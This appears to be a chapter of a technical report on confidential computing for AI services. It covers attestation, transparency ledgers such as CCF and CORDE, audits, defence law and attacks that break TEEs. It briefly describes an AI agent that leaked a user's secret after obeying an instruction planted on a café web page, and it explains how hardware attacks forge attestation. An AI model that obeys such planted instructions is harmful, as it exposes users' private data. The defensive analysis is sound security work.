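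Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025. sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on system design, quotes Meta's plan to have a third party publish a log covering the confidential virtual machines. According to the notes, the phone looks up the attested hash in the log before it continues. They also explain that a separate log operator is useful because a company that runs both the service and the log could add a hash afterwards to match whatever it had been running. The notes are a second-hand account of a plan, so they are weak evidence of how well the finished service works.

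| Service | What the log contains | Who can inspect it | Does the phone refuse unlogged code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of all code on the nodes | Anyone, with software images following within 90 days | Yes |
| Google Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Hashes of server programs | Anyone can read the hashes, but checking the running service needs Google's permission | No, Google's internal systems decide |
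| WhatsApp Private Processing, as planned | Hashes of the confidential virtual machines | Outsiders, through a third party's log | Yes, according to sysdesign-wiki |

Businesses that build their own services can get some of this ready-made. Google Cloud offers client software that sets up an attested, encrypted session before it sends a prompt. Shiina and colleagues also cite Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing, announced in 2024, as a service that runs models in TEEs, and mention similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

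### When the provider needs to see something

A provider that can't read conversations can't search them for misuse. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when someone rewords a refused question hundreds of times until one version is answered. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI previewed a safety system that doesn't retain data, while Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for business customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

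OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Until 2026, the safety systems compatible with that promise looked at each interaction separately. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The data stay on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal but not the conversation behind it. The promise already had one exception, under which OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

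In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI conference talk, Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can improve safety and privacy together, because safeguards don't need broad access to users' data. This is plausible for a single signal, but Shiina and colleagues point out that small signals add up over repeated reviews. Suppose each review returns one of 16 labels, which is 4 bits. After 1,000 reviews, a safety program that leaks data through these labels could have sent out 500 bytes, enough for a short medical history. A customer therefore needs the same evidence about the safety program as about the chatbot, and would also benefit from a list of every signal the program sent out.

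### CORDE and the record of what leaves

CORDE (November 2026), which Shiina and colleagues built at the company Acompany, produces such a list. It was the system behind the AI agent that leaked a secret to a café's web page. It requires a user's data, and anything derived from them, to stay inside the TEE unless the service first declares the disclosure. A declaration records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.

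When the agent wants to search the web, for example, it goes through these steps:

1. The agent's program writes a declaration with the search query, the search engine's name and the reason for the search.
2. It sends the declaration to a CCF ledger that runs in separate TEEs.
3. The ledger commits the declaration and confirms it.
4. The program sends the recorded query, unchanged, to the recorded recipient.

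Unlike an ordinary CCF ledger, CORDE's ledger waits for the commit before it replies, so the record isn't lost if one node crashes after the data have been sent. To keep the wait short, it signs its Merkle root after every update instead of after several.

The programming language Rust helps enforce the order. CORDE wraps each user's data in a special type that ordinary code can't open. The functions that send data outside accept only a different type. CORDE creates a value of that type after the ledger's confirmation, and a program can use it only once. An automatic checker also looks for code that would write private data to a file or a network connection without a declaration. It examined 41,622 low-level statements in the agent and its libraries in less than eight minutes. The checker doesn't cover the model server or the code that handles storage and communication, so people have to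 review those parts.

The ledger also helped after the café leak. The user found the secret in a declaration and sent the provider a summary without it. A second AI agent then read the saved conversation inside the TEE, traced the leak to the instruction on the web page and wrote a report. CORDE declared the report before releasing it to the provider. The report didn't contain the secret, but only because the language model had replaced it with a marker. If the model had left the secret in, the user could have seen the mistake in the ledger, but by then the provider would have received the secret.

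#### How two honest ledgers can deceive a user

Suppose the health chatbot uses this system and its provider starts two ledgers, A and B. Both run the approved code in genuine TEEs. The chatbot sends the patient's symptoms to an advertiser and correctly declares this in ledger A. When the patient asks for her records, the provider connects her to ledger B.

Ledger B passes attestation and its Merkle proofs are valid. Nobody has deleted the declaration from it, because the declaration was never there. In the split view described earlier, an operator shows two versions of one log. Here, each ledger has a single, correct history, so running both in TEEs doesn't help. The patient needs proof that the chatbot writes to the ledger she reads.

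CORDE gives each ledger an identity that can't be copied. A ledger generates a key pair inside its TEE when it is created, and the private key never leaves the ledger's protected nodes. Each copy of the chatbot receives one ledger's public key at start-up and can't change it afterwards. The phone then makes two comparisons:

- Before sending a question, it asks the chatbot which ledger key it uses. It can believe the answer because attestation has shown that the chatbot runs code that reports the key truthfully.
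- When it retrieves records, it accepts them only if their signatures lead back to the same key.

If the chatbot is tied to ledger A, records from ledger B fail the second comparison. If the provider publishes B's key as the correct one, the chatbot fails the first comparison and the phone sends nothing.

While the patient is offline, the provider could still load her saved conversations into another copy of the chatbot that writes to ledger B. CORDE prevents this by keeping the key to those conversations in ledger A, which releases it only to a copy that runs the approved code and is tied to ledger A.

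The patient also has to know she has received every record. The ledger numbers each user's declarations. It answers a request with a signed message containing the latest number and a random value the phone just sent. If the latest number is 12 and only 11 records arrive, the phone reports an error. The provider can't reuse last week's answer, which might have stopped at 9, because the random value would be wrong. The ledger also commits each read before answering, which avoids the out-of-date reads that CCF normally allows.

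#### Speed and tests

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE with AppWorld, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks on simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent used Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on an H100 GPU in confidential mode. It attempted 723 tasks with CORDE and the same tasks without declarations:

| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
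|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 | 96 |
| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |

CORDE added 0.44 per cent to the average task time. Each declaration took 43 milliseconds, which added up to about 0.8 seconds per task. The percentage is low partly because the model was slow. If a faster system made the same number of calls in 15 seconds, the declarations would add about 5 per cent, which users might notice but could probably accept.

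The success rate of 13 per cent is poor, but the rate and the agent's requests and answers were the same in both runs. This is good evidence that CORDE didn't change the agent's behaviour. A more capable agent might make more calls per task and so need more declarations.

In a separate test, a ledger with three small nodes recorded about 877 declarations per second. The AppWorld agent made about 0.12 declarations per second, so this ledger could serve roughly 7,300 such tasks at once. Increasing the number of simultaneous senders from 64 to 256 hardly changed throughput, but the minimum time for the slowest 5 per cent of requests rose from 153 to 399 milliseconds. A larger provider could give each business customer a separate ledger, because users need a complete view of only their own records.

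The researchers also compared the ledger with the requests that arrived at the simulated services. All 13,402 tool requests matched a declaration, including the tool's name and the data it received. When the researchers made the ledger fail, the agent didn't send the data. These tests cover the faults the designers thought of, and Shiina and colleagues don't present them as a formal proof.

#### What CORDE assumes

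CORDE needs intact TEEs. An attacker who reads the chatbot's memory can take conversations without making a declaration, and one who copies or rolls back the ledger's memory can hide declarations. The design also does not cover side channels, such as the timing of network traffic, or what recipients later do with the data.

The other main assumption is that the provider won't do anything that could make users distrust it if they noticed. A dishonest provider could declare an encrypted message that only it can read, or hide a diagnosis in the wording of an innocent-looking search query. CORDE would record the exact text, but the patient might not recognise what it meant. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider avoids this because the record could still be examined later.

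That deterrent works only if somebody reads the records. A patient whose agent carried out 20 tasks a day, with as many calls per task as in AppWorld, would receive about 370 declarations a day. She might search them for her name or diagnosis but probably wouldn't read them all. The deterrent is more plausible for a hospital that can pay staff or use software to monitor its declarations.

The provider could also destroy evidence by switching off the ledger's nodes. If too many nodes fail permanently, CORDE starts a new ledger with a new key and doesn't recover the old one. Patients then see an error instead of a list with missing entries, which is safer. But Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to tell an attack from an accident, so the provider could blame a crash. They suggest that future versions could copy records to a separate archive or to the users themselves.

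### Whether openness makes people more willing to share data

The user study in *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* tested how ordinary people react to such protections. The researchers recruited 817 non-experts between August and November 2024 and analysed the answers of 758. Participants watched a video about confidential computing and then rated six imaginary virtual assistants, each of which needed a different kind of personal data. For each assistant, the researchers randomly chose whether the code had been reviewed by nobody, the company's own staff, authorised outside experts or the open-source community.

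Participants were least comfortable with unreviewed software, whichever video they had seen. After a short video, they were most comfortable with review by outside experts, and rated review by the company's staff and by the community about equally. After a more detailed video, comfort rose steadily from staff to outside experts to the community, and three-quarters preferred community review to review by outside experts.

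Some of the difference came from misunderstandings. In the group with the short video, 18 per cent wrongly believed that reviewers could see or change users' data, so opening the code to everyone sounded to them like exposing their messages. Another 11 per cent of the informative written answers in this group treated outside experts as the only real experts or assumed they had better access to the system. With the detailed explanation, the first misunderstanding fell to 6 per cent and the second disappeared.

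The improvement can't all be attributed to the extra minute of video, because the researchers also replaced three true-or-false questions with ten multiple-choice ones and stopped describing the outside experts' access as "exclusive", a word that had misled some participants. The study measured what people said about fictional apps, which may differ from what they would do when a real app asked for their data.

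The written comments suggest that people care more about independence than about technical details. Of the 286 informative answers, 60 per cent mentioned impartiality, often because the writers expected a company's own reviewers to face pressure from their employer. Yet for medical data, participants were about as comfortable with a review by the company's staff as with one by outside experts or the community, and the longer explanation made no difference. If patients react the same way to the health chatbot, its provider would gain little trust by paying for an outside review, even though it would protect patients better.

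## Auditing a ledger and its operator

A patient's phone checks the receipt for one version of the chatbot. That check doesn't show whether the log also contains a release that nobody at the application provider remembers making, or whether the log's registration rules were ever broken. An auditor has to read the whole log to find out.

### The audit, step by step

Suppose the hospital group in the chatbot's consortium hires an auditor after a year, when the log has 1,200 entries. The auditor would:

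1. Obtain a complete copy of the ledger files and work on a separate computer.
2. Hash every entry, rebuild the Merkle tree and compare it with each root that the ledger signed along the way.
3. Repeat the registration checks for every statement, using the policy in force when it arrived.
4. Collect receipts from patients' phones and software suppliers, and confirm that each one matches an entry in the copy.
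5. Check the attestation report of every node that has joined, and match each change of code with the members' votes.
6. Ask the application provider's release staff to explain every signature in the company's name.

Microsoft's *Ledger Explorer concepts* describes two tools for reading an Azure confidential ledger. One is part of the Azure website and reads the live ledger, so the auditor relies on Microsoft's login system and website to show the data correctly. The other runs offline in a browser and reads exported files. It also shows who gained or lost access to the ledger over time, which the website doesn't. The offline tool is better for an audit, but an operator could still leave the latest entries out of the exported files. Checking the files against receipts from phones and suppliers would reveal the missing entries.

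Rebuilding the tree is the easy part. A tree with ten million entries has just under ten million hashes above the leaves, and a computer that calculates a million hashes per second would need about ten seconds to compute them.

Replaying the registrations takes more care because the rules can change. Suppose the consortium adopted a stricter policy at entry 400 that requires a registered source release for every build record. A build record without one is acceptable at entry 380 but not at entry 410. The replay can still miss abuse of the policy. If somebody relaxed the policy at entry 700, registered a spying version at 701 and restored the old rule at 702, all three entries would pass. The auditor therefore also has to read the policy changes and ask the members why they approved them.

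Collecting receipts guards against a second, hidden version of the ledger, which should be possible only if the TEEs fail. If the operator showed that version to one patient out of 100,000, receipts from 1,000 randomly chosen phones would have a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. To detect it reliably, the auditor would need receipts from nearly all the phones. 100,000 roots of 32 bytes each total only 3.2 megabytes, but patients would have to agree to send them.

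Microsoft publishes attestation evidence for the nodes of its Signing Transparency ledger and advises users to fetch it regularly to confirm that every node runs trusted, up-to-date components. An auditor can also build the ledger's published source code and compare the result with the measurements in that evidence.

Only people who know what the company meant to release can explain the signatures. Microsoft's sample entries help because they contain the source commit, branch and build number. The signer also adds a security version number, which should never fall from one release to the next. An auditor can ask the build team for the matching build and look for unknown signers or signatures made at odd hours. The right entries are harder to find than they should be, because Microsoft lists the same service ID for Azure confidential ledger and Signing Transparency, and gives the ledger's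 separate key identifier as "pending".

Microsoft describes a narrower audit that focuses on whether a statement is intact and its measurements match the expected values, without inspecting the rest of its contents. An auditor would confirm that a spying version is a genuine entry but wouldn't learn that nobody had planned its release.

### An outside review of Signing Transparency

An auditor who reads the entries also depends on the log's software working correctly. IOActive examined the software behind Signing Transparency for Microsoft from 28 April to 13 June 2025. Its *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) covers the service's code and the supporting parts of CCF as of 14 April.

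The consultants read the code and tested a three-node copy of the service in Azure. They sent it 100,000 damaged messages, each made by flipping up to four bits in a valid one. Such messages normally fail the signature check, so this mainly tested the code that reads a message before checking its signature. The consultants also fed random programs to the JavaScript engine that runs policies and votes, and saw no reproducible crashes.

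Microsoft makes nine claims about the service:

| Microsoft's claim | Reviewers' remark |
|---|---|
| The service is transparent, attestable and auditable | Supported; it relies on well-established cryptography |
| The ledger is immutable, tamper-proof, tamper-evident and auditable | True for access through the service's interface; physical protection depends on the storage, which should be write-once |
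| Receipts guarantee that data are in the ledger | Supported by CCF's cryptography |
| The ledger and policy engine are open source and reproducible | The code is open source; users can verify the service because its start-up process adds it to the ledger |
| The service runs in a TEE | Hardware not examined; each deployment needs its own check |
| The service enforces registration policies before adding data | It validates requests cryptographically, but user access depends on the start-up process |
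| Updates to the service satisfy its registration policies, and its TEE code is auditable | The policies are configurable and the code is auditable |
| Customers can look up what the service, and the services that use it, have run in production | The ledger keeps this history in a form that nobody can modify |
| The ledger always records code updates to the services that use it | An update has to be in the ledger before it can run |

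Some of these remarks don't fully support the claims they accompany. The remark on open source doesn't mention rebuilding the programs to see whether the results match. Being able to configure policies doesn't show that Microsoft has configured strict ones.

IOActive reported four findings, only one of which affected security. The function that passes the contents of AMD attestation reports to CCF's scripts filled two fields, the hash of a signing key and the report's ID, with unspecified data. A programmer had apparently copied a few lines and forgotten to change a variable name. A script that relied on either field could have compared the wrong data. The consultants rated the likelihood high, the impact low and the overall risk medium, and they confirmed that Microsoft had fixed the error.

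The other three findings were for information only:

- A development script downloaded the TLA+ tools, which model the consensus protocol, without verifying them cryptographically. The tools aren't part of the production system.
- The JavaScript engine has functions that can run operating system commands. CCF's version leaves them out, and a test policy that tried to call one failed.
- A public interface reveals internal network addresses and machine names. The consultants found no way to exploit these. They suggested restricting access, but accepted that Microsoft might keep the interface open for the sake of transparency.

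This is a good result for the code, but the assessment left out the hardware, the start-up process and any claim that depends on how Microsoft runs the production service. The consultants praised the mathematical description of CCF's consensus protocol but didn't verify it themselves. Microsoft writes that the assessment "confirmed the service met its security commitments", which is broader than what the consultants concluded.

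### Trusting the first entries

A new log of this kind needs a policy and a list of accepted authorities before it can check its first statement, but both are themselves supposed to be registered statements. To solve this bootstrap problem, Birkholz and colleagues' supply-chain standard allows the operator to build the first policy and authorities into the software, install them through a separate management interface, or let the log accept a first policy without checks. With each method, somebody chooses the first keys, policy and code, and everyone who uses the log later relies on that choice.

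Suppose the cloud operator secretly adds an authority that it controls to the chatbot log's first list of accepted authorities. A year later, that authority issues a false certificate in the application provider's name, and the operator uses it to register a spying version of the chatbot. The signature traces back to an accepted authority, so the statement passes both the original checks and the auditor's replay. IOActive compares a compromised bootstrap to the theft of cryptographic keys, and recommends a bootstrap that others can repeat and verify.

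A client can make three comparisons before relying on a new log:

- The first policy, authorities and users in the ledger should be the ones the members agreed on.
- The measurement in the first node's attestation report should match a build of the published source code.
- The log's public key should be the one that the attested software created.

A patient's phone has no practical way to confirm with five organisations what they agreed, so the hospital group could make the comparisons once and sign a statement containing the log's public key and the hash of the first entries. The patient's app would then need to check only that statement.

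### When a successor replaces the ledger

CCF's recovery process creates a successor ledger, which endorses the old ledger's receipts. A malicious operator could recover from a shorter copy of the old ledger, so *COSE Receipts with CCF* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025), an early draft of the CCF receipt format, advises clients to check that the successor contains their latest receipt before using it.

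Suppose entry 1,150 of the 1,200 in the chatbot's log records the spying version. The operator claims that most of the nodes have crashed and starts a successor from the first 1,100 entries. The successor's Merkle proofs are valid and its nodes pass attestation, but its log no longer contains the evidence of the spying version.

A phone with a receipt for entry 1,180 would find the gap, but one whose latest receipt is for entry 1,050 would not. Clients are therefore better protected if they compare receipts and check the ledger for the newest entry that any of them can prove. Entries after that one can still disappear without any client noticing.

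Microsoft also advises users to track identity changes in the ledger's governance records, where they should be able to spot an unannounced successor. A real crash can also cause a missing entry, but clients should stop using the successor until the operator has explained the gap.

### Who reads the logs

The best evidence on whether anyone notices a bad entry comes from website certificates, and it is mixed. Google found Thawte's false google.com certificate by searching the logs, but Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, missed twelve certificates for one of its own addresses.

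Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. 1.1.1.1 is the address of a service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for periods ranging from about nine days to more than three months.

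Fina had published the certificates in public logs. Cloudflare helps to run those logs and operates a service that warns customers about suspicious certificates. But its own system didn't raise alerts for certificates that named an IP address. It also had too little filtering to pick out suspicious certificates from the many legitimate ones, so Cloudflare hadn't turned on alerts for every domain it owned.

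Outsiders noticed the certificates instead, and someone posted about them on Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent to them directly before they picked up a third from a public mailing list on 3 September.

Fina said that the certificates were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The discovery was partly luck, because most programs that use the look-up service accept certificates that aren't in any log. If Fina hadn't logged them, probably nobody would have known. Still, outsiders took about 18 months to notice certificates that Cloudflare should have easily recognised as false.

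If a company registered 50,000 software statements a week and its monitor flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 50 alerts to investigate every week. The company would do better to match each entry automatically with an approved release and show staff only the entries without a match.

Monitoring tools for software logs are improving. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to get a monitor of Sigstore's log ready for production use. The monitor checks that nobody has altered old entries and notifies developers when a new entry uses their identity. Developers can run it as an automated task on GitHub, and Sigstore's *rekor-monitor* (2024) recommends doing so every hour. People who publish packages in the programming language Go can simply subscribe to alerts, but in December 2025 Trail of Bits still listed a similar service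 for Sigstore as a next step.

The monitor would have helped against some of the attacks of 2026. The TanStack attackers used the project's own release process, so the monitor would probably have alerted the maintainers. With hourly checks, though, the alert could have arrived almost an hour after a release that took six minutes. The LiteLLM attackers used a stolen token to bypass the release process, so there would have been no signature for the monitor to find.

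Outside requirements can lead someone to read a ledger regularly. Microsoft uses Azure confidential ledger to track changes to its internal applications for compliance with SOX, an American law on financial reporting. Companies covered by SOX have to satisfy auditors every year, which gives someone a reason to read those records. A log of AI software doesn't automatically have a regular reader.

### What US defence law requires

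*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the US Secretary of Defense to develop a physical security and cybersecurity framework for the AI systems the Department of Defense buys, but it doesn't require a tamper-evident log. The framework has to cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The department must then change its contract rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems follow the framework.

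The section applies to a system's source code, model weights, training data and evaluation software, among other components. Chips aren't among the listed examples, though counterfeit parts would presumably include them. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements should protect them about as well as national security systems are protected. Lawmakers also told the department to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

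The text doesn't mention provenance records, signed statements or hardware attestation either. The finished framework could require all of these, but the section sets no deadline for finishing it. The department only had to send Congress a progress report within 180 days, by 16 June 2026.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to introduce its own AI security policy. The policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks and include standards for auditing and monitoring. Section 1512 doesn't require a log or provenance records either. According to King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026), the wider act also contains domestic sourcing requirements and expands purchasing bans tied to foreign adversaries. Such rules give contractors a practical reason to record where their parts come from.

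The framework in Section 1513 must, where feasible, build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for assessing contractors' security, which is under review. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that the department suspended requirements due to start on 10 November. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that officials were still working through contractors' comments in September. Contractors therefore can't yet tell what evidence of origin they will have to provide.

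Neither section covers a civilian hospital that buys a health chatbot, so the hospital would have to put its demands in the contract. Large buyers can already get such evidence, as Microsoft does through signed manifests from its hardware suppliers. The hospital could ask for a receipt for every release, the right to copy the complete ledger files, and prompt notice of any successor ledger. It should also ask the provider to name someone to explain unexpected entries.

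## Physical attacks on the hardware that signs the evidence

A hospital can require receipts and ledger copies in its contract, but the attestation reports behind them depend on keys inside processors the hospital will never see. If one of those keys leaked, the hashes, the Merkle proofs and the application provider's signature on version 4.3 of the chatbot would still work, but the hospital would lose the evidence that a particular machine runs that version and blocks access by the machine's operator.

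Suppose an attacker extracts the attestation key from an Intel server, copies it to an ordinary laptop and redirects a patient's phone there. When the phone sends a fresh challenge, the attacker's program writes a report with the approved launch measurement, a recent firmware version, debugging off and a public key whose private half is on the laptop. The program signs the report with the stolen key and adds the provider's signed statement and the log's receipt, both genuine. Every check on the phone succeeds, and the phone sends the patient's question to the unprotected laptop.

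### Three attacks in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs). Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attacks are much cheaper than the laboratory that defenders of TEEs used to say was needed to steal a signing key. One earlier estimate put the equipment at about $170,000.

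| Attack | Cost of equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Reading and changing protected memory |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracting keys by observing memory traffic |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Forging Intel reports and extracting keys from protected programs |

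Battering RAM is an active attack. Its interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attacker needs limited physical access to the server's motherboard. WireTap is a passive attack. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) describes how researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract cryptographic keys from memory traffic. Neither attack relies on a software bug, according to Keysight (2025).

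Both attacks were limited to DDR4, an older generation of memory. Within a month, TEE.fail showed that newer servers were vulnerable too. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster*, their conference summary, that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted the key that certifies Intel's attestation keys from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to machines with current security updates. They could then sign reports for SGX or TDX on any computer, without a TEE.

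On a current AMD Zen 5 processor, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report extracting AMD's attestation key. Even without the attestation key, an operator that stole the private key for the chatbot's encrypted connection could read patients' questions while the genuine program kept producing genuine reports.

TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that calls it a three-minute attack. A cloud operator already controls the building and the operating system, so these requirements would stop an outsider much more often than they would stop the operator.

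#### The effect on Nvidia GPUs

Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation without needing to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. They presented the attestation of a genuine GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. A language-model interface and a programming notebook both passed this way while running with no TEE protection.

This worked because the confidential virtual machine on the CPU is the trust anchor for the GPU, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Binding the GPU report to the Intel report doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker who can sign Intel reports can put any GPU report inside one. The model provider would then release the key to the chatbot's weights to a computer that might not have a confidential GPU.

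### Two weaknesses in memory encryption

Server processors encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. If "yes" at one address becomes 7f…, an observer who learns this can recognise "yes" there every time. Patterns like this can reveal a key while a program is using it, even though the observer hasn't broken the encryption.

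The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor can't check whether a block is the latest one written to that address. Suppose a protected program changes a setting from "version 4.2 allowed" to "version 4.2 blocked". If an attacker keeps the old encrypted block in place, it still decrypts correctly, and the program reads the old setting.

Intel's earlier SGX for PCs protected memory more strongly, but only up to 512 megabytes. Server versions protect up to a terabyte. The chatbot's weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, more than 270 times the old limit, so manufacturers had a good reason to look for a method with less overhead.

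#### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that exploits the missing freshness on DDR5 servers by making selected writes to memory disappear. The parts cost $159, excluding development and assembly, and installation takes minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely in software and needs control of the server's operating system or hypervisor.

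On Intel TDX, the researchers started a virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. An operator could use this to run a spying version of the chatbot on a genuine server in its own data centre and obtain a report for version 4.3, without extracting any key.

TDX has an optional mode, called cryptographic integrity, with stronger checks on memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop could read another virtual machine's memory and switch that machine into debugging mode only in TDX's default mode, but could produce a false launch measurement in both modes. DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers describe forged attestation only for Intel.

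### Attacks in 2026 that need only software

Chip makers say their security guarantees don't cover physical attacks, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor. Several software-only attacks in 2026 defeated that protection.

*Mior* (2026) describes how a hypervisor can interfere with an AMD processor during start-up so that critical memory protections stay uninitialised even though the checks pass. The hypervisor can then read and change confidential virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, due at a security conference in 2027, describes how privileged software can recover data from confidential virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

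The worst result for attestation concerns AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD had designed this derivation so that a flaw in old firmware couldn't endanger new firmware. In simplified form, the chip hashes a root seed repeatedly, and newer firmware receives a value from earlier in the chain:

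- Firmware with security version 24 receives the value after 231 hashes.
- Firmware with security version 23 receives the value after 232 hashes.

Someone who breaks version 23 can't reverse the last hash to get the value for version 24, but someone with the root seed can calculate the value for every version. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in old firmware, then used a second flaw to extract the seed.

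The model provider's rule, "security version at least 23", therefore doesn't protect against this attack. The operator could install the old firmware, extract the seed and sign a report with version 24. Updating the firmware afterwards wouldn't change the seed. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and they have published the code. A provider with sensitive data should probably reject all Milan chips, since it can't tell which chips' seeds have already been extracted.

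### The vendors' position and the remote user

In its response to the DDR4 attacks, Intel (2025) says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. It cites its own 2021 publication and doesn't plan to assign the attacks a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on three newer generations of Xeon processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

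*AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* defends the exclusion of physical attacks from the threat model, which assumes that whoever physically hosts the hardware will not attack it. It argues that the new attacks "confirm rather than refute" this decision. That position is consistent, and buyers who read the technical documents had fair warning, but it is less helpful to customers who chose confidential computing because the host might be dishonest.

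*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific problem, which is that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. The company that runs an AI service knows which data centre it rents, but its users have no cryptographic way to find out. The chatbot's application provider could promise a well-guarded data centre but keep the server in its own office, where it could install an interposer. The patient cannot judge whether the vendor's assumption about the host is reasonable, because the attestation report doesn't identify the host.

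De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might get access even to a guarded building, including technicians, contractors and authorities with legal powers. Someone could also install an interposer or swap in a modified memory module before the server arrives.

An encrypted connection can also fail to protect data if the client doesn't know which machine is answering. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented the attacks. The affected services include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

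*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that the danger is narrower when the report includes the server's certificate or public key, as it does for the chatbot. The attacker then needs either the matching private key or the processor's attestation key. This is a reasonable defence of the better designs, but an attacker can use TEE.fail to steal both kinds of key on Intel machines.

### What a broken TEE does to a ledger

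A CCF ledger is unusually exposed to the compromise of a single machine. All its nodes share the key that signs receipts and the secret that encrypts private entries, so an attacker who can read one node's memory may obtain both. The attacker could also steal a key from a processor at home, use it to sign a false report, and request to join the ledger as a new node. If the consortium lets the operator replace machines without a vote, the existing nodes would then send the attacker both the signing key and the encryption secret.

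With the signing key, the cloud operator could create a receipt for the spying version of the chatbot without recording that version in the ledger that everyone else reads. The phone also checks the application provider's signature, so the provider would still have to sign the spying version, perhaps under legal pressure. But the operator could then hide that signature, which the patient could have counted on appearing in public before the break.

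A single compromised node can also divide the live ledger. Suppose a ledger has nodes A, B and C, and the operator has compromised B and cut the connection between A and C. A node should vote only once in each election, but B votes for both A and C. A and B then commit version 4.3 as the next entry, while C and B commit the spying version in the same position, even though A and C both follow the protocol. CCF's majority rule protects against nodes that crash, but it relies on the TEEs to make nodes follow the protocol.

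| What the attacker has | What becomes possible | What can still expose the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| One broken node | False receipts, stolen private entries and conflicting branches | Files on honest nodes, outside copies and earlier receipts |
| A majority of the nodes | All of that, and a false ledger that keeps running without the honest nodes | Outside copies, earlier receipts and any files the honest nodes kept |
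| The vendor's key for certifying processors | Imaginary processors that pass attestation for any service that accepts the vendor | Outside copies of each ledger and its earlier receipts |

The difference between one node and a majority matters less if the same operator has physical access to all the nodes. A leaked vendor key would be much worse, because it would affect every ledger and AI service that trusts that vendor's processors. None of the attacks described here obtained such a key. The keys stolen with TEE.fail and from Milan belong to individual processors.

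Old evidence survives in all three cases. An auditor who copied the first 1,180 entries last month can compare them with any new version of the ledger, and two phones can still reveal a split view by comparing roots. The attacker also can't forge votes by the members unless the members' separate keys leak.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that a compromised TEE platform may allow "invalid and incompatible ledger branches". They recommend regular audits of the ledger's consistency and of its nodes' attestation reports. The consistency audits are the better protection. The TEE.fail attack succeeded on fully updated machines, so a node's reports could look perfect even after the node was compromised.

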